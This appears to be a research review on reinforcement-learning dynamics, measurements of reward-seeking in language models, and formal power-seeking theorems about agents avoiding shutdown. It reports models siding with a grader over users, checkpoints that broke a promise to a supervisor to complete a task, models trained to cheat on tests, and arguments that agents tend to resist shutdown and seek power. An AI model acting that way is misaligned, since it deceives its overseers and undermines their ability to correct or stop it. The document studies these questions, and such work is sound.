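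If developers use only a few reward functions, a system may do well enough with a separate motive for each. But in an unfamiliar environment, none of those motives may be suitable, while a system that chooses actions by predicting their reward may do well without learning a new motive. Training then strengthens this general strategy in every environment where it helps. A flawed reward puts the motives that developers intend at a disadvantage, because a system that always does what they want will sometimes earn less than the maximum reward.

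How often training can reinforce each strategy also matters. If 10,000 updates are spread evenly over 10 environments, a strategy that works in only one of them can be reinforced by at most 1,000 updates. With 1,000 environments, that limit falls to 10, while a strategy that works in every environment can still be reinforced by all 10,000.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Arguments about these pressures have been mostly qualitative, and the framework is meant to give researchers a common way to compare and test them.

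An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. It divides a system's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't, and lets the system improve at both. In a single environment, reasoning about reward can become dominant if it works better from the start and the direct approach doesn't improve too quickly, or if it improves fast enough to catch up. Adding environments favours it if it has an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as direct skills do. The rarer such reasoning is at first, the more environments it needs to become dominant, and the relation is roughly linear on a log-log plot. If these conditions hold in real training, reward should predict a system's behaviour better as its training becomes more varied.

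The model assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a system that reasons about reward. Its author calls this assumption unrealistic. A commenter on the post also objected that reasoning about reward takes resources. If a system needs skill at the task anyway, it may gain more by improving that skill than by also thinking about the grader.

The standard remedy for learning the wrong goal has long been to vary the training environments. If the maze doors had come in many colours, an agent that looked for red things would have failed in training. But every training environment has a grader, so adding environments doesn't eliminate a policy that correctly works out what the grader rewards. Adding them can eliminate a policy that does the intended task, if the new graders make mistakes.

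### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

We can tell whether a model follows the task or the grader only when the two require different behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created such cases by changing what models believed. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

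Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is unreliable because a model may recognise the test. In one transcript, a model sided with users because it thought graders would reward that. The researchers instead trained models on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and a second copy learned the reverse. The documents cover both preferences because a model that learned only the grader's might assume that users share it.

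If R is the rate at which a copy of the model uses style f, the measure of reward-seeking is

logit R(grader prefers f, users don't) − logit R(users prefer f, grader doesn't),

where logit R = log(R/(1 − R)). A positive number means that the model sides with the grader.

As a check, they applied the method to three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority for all three on short programming tasks. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's lean towards the grader.

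A further test used four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear on short programming tasks but mixed on some others.

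In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader wants completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants completion | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

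We can predict most of the late checkpoint's choices by treating the grader's supposed preference as the model's utility, but this works much less well for the early checkpoint. The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time even before it read the documents, so its behaviour changed most when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. We can predict its behaviour from the reward it expects, which may differ from the reward a real grader would give.

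The method also distinguished models that outside researchers had trained to cheat on tests from their originals. When choosing between two coding styles, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while the version trained to cheat shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that steering Claude Fable 5 away from its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is evidence that a trained policy can use a representation of its grader to earn reward, but it doesn't show that the model values reward for its own sake. The measure Højmark and colleagues use doesn't distinguish that from seeking reward as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to the model's goals.

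Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers doesn't always make a model noticeably more reward-seeking. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce this effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after such training, and did not find it. A researcher who wants to treat reward as a model's utility therefore has to test that model.

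### Which reward a system might pursue

A system that pursues reward could still have any of several goals. Redwood Research distinguishes seeking reward for a whole episode, seeking the return on each separate action, and seeking to influence how the deployed system behaves. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, every action has the same return as the whole episode, so systems with the first two goals behave identically. Their behaviour can differ when there are several rewards. With γ = 0.9, a system that maximises the discounted return on its current action would choose a reward of 1 now over 1.05 on the next step, while one that maximises the episode's total would wait.

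Developers could openly let a system set its own reward in a sealed test. A system that cares only about reward in the current episode would choose the maximum if it believed the offer. A system that seeks influence, and so wants to be deployed, might refuse because accepting could lead the developers to retrain it.

A deployed system may have no grader. Redwood Research considers it unclear what a reward-seeking system would do then, though it might act as if it were still in training. The training reward assigns no value to outcomes that no grader will score, so anyone who uses that reward as the system's utility function has to add an assumption about their value. Similarly, AIXI's designer has to decide what a history is worth after the agent dies.

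## Power-seeking theorems when the model of the agent changes

Even if we don't know a trained system's goal, we may be able to predict some of its behaviour, because some things are useful for many goals. For example, a robot can't deliver parcels or water plants if it is switched off. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued from this that highly intelligent agents with very different goals would tend to preserve themselves and acquire resources, an idea known as instrumental convergence.

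*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) presents the first formal theory of power-seeking tendencies. It assumes that an agent follows an optimal policy and counts the reward functions for which that policy keeps the agent's options open. This count can change when the model of the agent changes, even if the new model can express every goal that the old one could.

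### Counting reward functions

A guard is about to switch off the parcel robot at the end of its shift. The robot can let this happen, or leave by a corridor and stay for ever in one of three rooms: the office, the storeroom or the loading bay. Rewards depend only on the state, and the robot maximises its long-run average reward, so only the state it ends up in matters.

There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 0 to the four end states. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, and leaving is optimal in the other 18. Any four different numbers give the same split, so if the rewards are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, shutdown is best with probability 1/4.

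Turner and colleagues define the orbit of a reward function as the set of reward functions we can get by rearranging its rewards among states. One option "tends to be optimal" over another if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour the first as favour the second. Roughly, this holds whenever the first option's possible futures contain a copy of the second's. In the example, swapping shutdown with the office turns shutdown's only future into one of the corridor's three. The same swap turns any reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours leaving. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so in every orbit at least as many favour leaving as favour shutdown.

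They define the power of a state as the average reward that an optimal agent could get from there on, over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where V*(s) is the value of the best policy for a randomly drawn reward function R. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. With independent rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The corridor has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three.

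An action that leads to a state with more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. In a small environment described by Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The second action is still optimal with probability 2/3, because the more powerful state is a detour for most reward functions.

The theorems assume rewards on states, a finite MDP and an optimal policy. The shutdown result also depends on the discount factor γ. If γ is 0, the robot compares only the reward for being off with the reward for being in the corridor. With independent random rewards, each option is better half the time.

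### Utilities over states, observations and actions

Suppose utility depends on the robot's actions instead of where it ends up. After its first choice, the robot sends one of three commands, one for each room. If the robot is off, the command has no effect but is still part of the action history. There are six possible action histories, and three of them begin with shutdown. With independent random utilities, shutdown is now best with probability 1/2.

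Longer histories make the difference larger. Suppose the robot can go to any of the three rooms at each of ten steps, and then stays forever in the room it chose last.

| What the random utility depends on | Possibilities after shutdown | Possibilities after leaving | Probability that shutdown is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | 1 | 3 | 1/4 |
| Sequence of observations | 1 | 59,049 | 1/59,050 |
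| Sequence of actions, recorded even after shutdown | 59,049 | 59,049 | 1/2 |
| Sequence of actions, recorded until shutdown | 1 | 59,049 | 1/59,050 |

An agent in an ordinary MDP keeps choosing actions after it reaches a terminal state, though they have no effect, so the third row is less artificial than it may look. A real robot sends no commands when it is off. The probability of 1/2 therefore depends on a model in which the agent is outside its environment and keeps acting after shutdown.

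In a deterministic environment, every utility function over final states is also a utility function over action histories, so anything proved about a particular goal in the first description also holds in the second. Results that count goals do not carry over, because a random utility function over action histories almost never depends only on the final state. It would have to give the same value to all 59,049 histories that begin with shutdown. Potential shaping does not cause this problem, because swapping states in a shaped reward function gives a shaped version of the swapped original, and shaping preserves optimal policies.

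Instrumental convergence therefore doesn't follow from utility maximisation alone. A typical utility function over recorded actions makes some arbitrary sequence of commands optimal, much like the goal of Shah's twitching robot. The tendency to stay on appears only if utility depends on what happens in the world and shutdown leaves fewer possible outcomes.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives an example in which the two ways of counting favour different actions. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, suppose the player has five possible actions and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If we attach random rewards to the actions, there is a 4/5 probability that the best action is one of the other four, all of which lead to the player's death. If we attach the rewards to later outcomes, climbing down is usually best because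 it leaves far more outcomes within reach.

### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli also show that the agent doesn't have to be optimal. They consider any procedure that takes a parameter θ, such as a reward function, and produces an outcome in a set A with probability f(A | θ). The procedure is retargetable from A to B if a single permutation of the parameter turns every θ with f(A | θ) > f(B | θ) into a θ′ with f(A | θ′) < f(B | θ′).

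Suppose n permutations do this, always produce allowed parameters, and never produce the same parameter twice. Then in every orbit, at least n times as many parameters favour B as favour A. For the robot, A is shutdown and B contains the three rooms. Swapping shutdown's reward with each room's reward in turn gives three permutations, so n = 3, which matches the split of 18 to 6.

This theorem covers any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of outcomes, if B contains enough copies of A. It doesn't require a fully observable MDP, but Turner and Tadepalli don't know how to apply it to partially observable environments with infinitely many states.

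The procedure doesn't have to be competent either. A robot that always picks the end state with the lowest reward also avoids shutdown for 18 of the 24 assignments. One that picks an end state at random avoids shutdown three times in four, whatever the rewards are. A robot that always accepts shutdown isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

A policy on its own has no parameter to permute. Turner and Tadepalli therefore treat retargetability as a property of the process that trains a policy, and power-seeking as a property of the resulting policy. Whether a training process is retargetable depends partly on how well it explores. In Montezuma's Revenge, an older algorithm called DQN never learns to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items elsewhere can't make it leave. An algorithm that can explore the next three rooms might stay in the first room if the key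 there is worth more than a sword in another room. Swapping the two values then makes it leave to find the sword.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power. But developers can also use a retargetable method to train an agent that accepts shutdown. The theorem describes what happens for most settings of the reward, but developers don't choose a setting at random.

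### Agents whose goals come from training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider an agent after training has narrowed its possible goals to the reward functions for which its behaviour in training was optimal. The parcel robot's training, for example, was consistent with both taking parcels to the office and taking them to the scanner.

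The agent then enters a new state, where it can shut down or carry on. Training does not constrain the rewards of states that the agent never visited, so swapping those rewards should give another goal that fits. Let n be the number of reachable states that the agent can keep returning to, with more than one expected visit to each after discounting. Krakovna and Kramar prove that at least n/(n + 1) of the fitting goals favour carrying on. With three rooms, this lower bound is again 3/4.

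To turn this proportion into a prediction, they make several assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal in training, and a reward function can represent it.
- Training selects this goal at random, with equal probability, from all those that fit.
- There are finitely many states and actions, and no reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent can't get from the new state back to any state it visited in training.

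It also seems necessary that swapping the rewards of the new states doesn't make an action the agent never tried in training better than the one it took. This could happen if the untried action leads to those states, and the new goal would then no longer fit the agent's behaviour.

The ban on negative rewards matters because this agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, whereas in the model of Turner and colleagues it collects it forever. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the rewards for shutdown and the three rooms are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Staying in a room is worth ten times its reward, so shutdown is best with probability 1/4,000. As with AIXI, subtracting 1 from every reward changes the result. The agent then receives a room's negative reward repeatedly but the one for shutdown only once, so shutdown is best with probability 0.86.

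### Redrawing the shutdown state

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems are a poor guide to what agents will do. In one example, designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move through freely but never leave. The agent only does something harmless there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that entering it tends to be optimal. With nine Dreamland states and three rooms, for instance, the best end state is in Dreamland with probability 3/4.

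This creates a dilemma. If agents would prefer Dreamland, designers have an easy way to keep them from causing harm. If a sophisticated agent would instead notice that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them about equally, then the number of states doesn't tell us what it will do, and we can't infer much from shutdown being a single state either.

The post *MDPs are not subjective* gives the best reply, in answer to a similar objection that what looks like one state might really be a million. According to the post, the agent's implementation and the dynamics of its task determine the states, so a modeller can't redraw them at will. Drawing nine shutdown states on paper therefore doesn't change how the agent behaves. An agent built to distinguish nine kinds of shutdown and value each separately would be a different agent, and the theorem may be right about how it would behave.

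This is a good reply for a program whose designer writes down its states and rewards. It helps less with a neural network, because no one writes down the outcomes that its learned goal distinguishes. The probability that shutdown is best returns to 1/4 if the nine kinds of shutdown always have the same value, since they then count as one, but it is 3/4 if their values vary independently. To choose between these numbers, we need evidence about which outcomes training can make an agent value separately.

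### Most permutations and most agents

Thorstad also objects to the step from "most permutations" to "most agents". Suppose someone could help an old woman cross the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values helping her most. Of the 24 ways to reassign the person's values among the four acts, 18 make a crime the best option. It doesn't follow that the person could easily have become a criminal, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make that more likely.

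Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others, and they expect designers to try to specify good reward functions. But they add that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

A preference for simple goals could also cancel the majority. Suppose each extra bit in a goal's description halves its probability. It takes about log₂ n bits to specify which of n swaps to apply, so each swapped goal may be only 1/n times as probable as the original. All n together may then be no more probable than the original, which favours shutdown. The counting argument therefore no longer rules out that simple goals favour shutdown, though this doesn't show that they do.

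Thorstad's comparison also has a gap. We know that upbringing steers nearly everyone away from murder, but Thorstad only expects that a superintelligent system with imperfect moral learning and imperfect training data would still conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. Krakovna and Kramar's model describes the opposite case, in which the agent meets situations so new that its training doesn't limit how it values them. How far training carries over to new situations is an empirical question that counting permutations can't settle.

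### Power as a larger set of lotteries

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replaces MDPs with a finite tree of choices and chance events, and rewards with utilities of final outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility. It has more power at one position than at another if it can bring about a larger set of lotteries from the first.

Tarsney draws the agent's utility function at random. The distribution must treat all outcomes alike, give every region of possible utility functions some probability, and give zero probability to valuing all outcomes equally. The probability that the agent chooses position X over position Y depends on how the set of lotteries available from X relates to the set available from Y.

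| Relation between the sets | The random agent's choice |
|---|---|
| X offers all of Y's lotteries and others too | X is more likely |
| Y's lotteries lie entirely in the interior of X's set | X is certain |
| X offers a relabelled copy of Y's lotteries and others too | X is at least as likely |
| A relabelled copy of Y's lotteries lies in the interior of X's set | X is more likely |

A lottery is in the interior of a set if the set also contains every lottery that differs from it only slightly. If Y's best lottery is in the interior of the set available from another position, an agent in that position can improve on it by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The agent will therefore accept some loss or risk to reach that position.

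The proofs of the first two results don't assume that the distribution treats outcomes alike, so Dreamland doesn't affect them. If the parcel robot can stay on and still shut down later with exactly the same outcome, then staying on is at least as good for every utility function over outcomes. If its utility function ranks the shutdown outcome highest, the robot is indifferent between shutting down now and staying on to shut down later. The results about relabelled copies do use the assumption, and the objections to the earlier counts apply to them too.

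Even the first result depends on what counts as an outcome. If utility depends on the whole history, shutting down now and shutting down later are different outcomes, so an agent that stays on can no longer reach every outcome that shutdown offers. Tarsney also notes that an agent might dislike seeking power in itself, in which case no choice is certain. But if we know nothing about the agent, such a dislike seems no more likely than a liking for power, so the weaker results might still hold. An agent with incomplete preferences, such as the one Thornley proposes, has no single utility function to draw, so these results don't cover it.

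Most real choices close some options and open others, and then it may be impossible to rank positions by power. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions can predict the random agent's choices without further information about its goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can give any one outcome a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

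| Agent's utilities | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants power to avoid the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants power to promote the best. Both kinds of agent can be drawn from distributions that are symmetric across outcomes.

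The theory predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Few other positions would be as good under any utility function. Tarsney expects the theory to predict much less about agents in a world like today's, where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life.

### From staying on to taking control

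Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". Their theorems don't establish this. A state has power in their sense if the agent can achieve many goals from it, regardless of how this affects other agents.

Tarsney uses an example to show that agents can have this kind of power without dominating anyone. Some friends are ordering a pizza, and all of them are so deferential that they would accept any suggestion. Each can bring about any choice of toppings, so each has absolute power without having taken any from the others. Agents that want different things and won't defer are more likely to have to compete for power. A theorem about disempowering people would therefore need to model other agents and what they want.

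Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate in informal arguments: that power would help achieve many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that many would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. For example, money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too.

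This example doesn't refute the theorems, because a reward function in their sense already covers everything the agent cares about, including any objection to robbery. The argument's weaker step is treating an actual system's reward function as a typical member of its orbit. The third claim needs further support, because an agent may be able to keep its options open without taking control of anything. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people could even close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

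The 1/2, 3/4 and n/(n + 1) in these theorems are proportions of possible goals. Treating them as probabilities for an actual system requires evidence about what its goals can depend on and how training selects among them. Tarsney points out that a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, but the theorems alone do not establish that chance.
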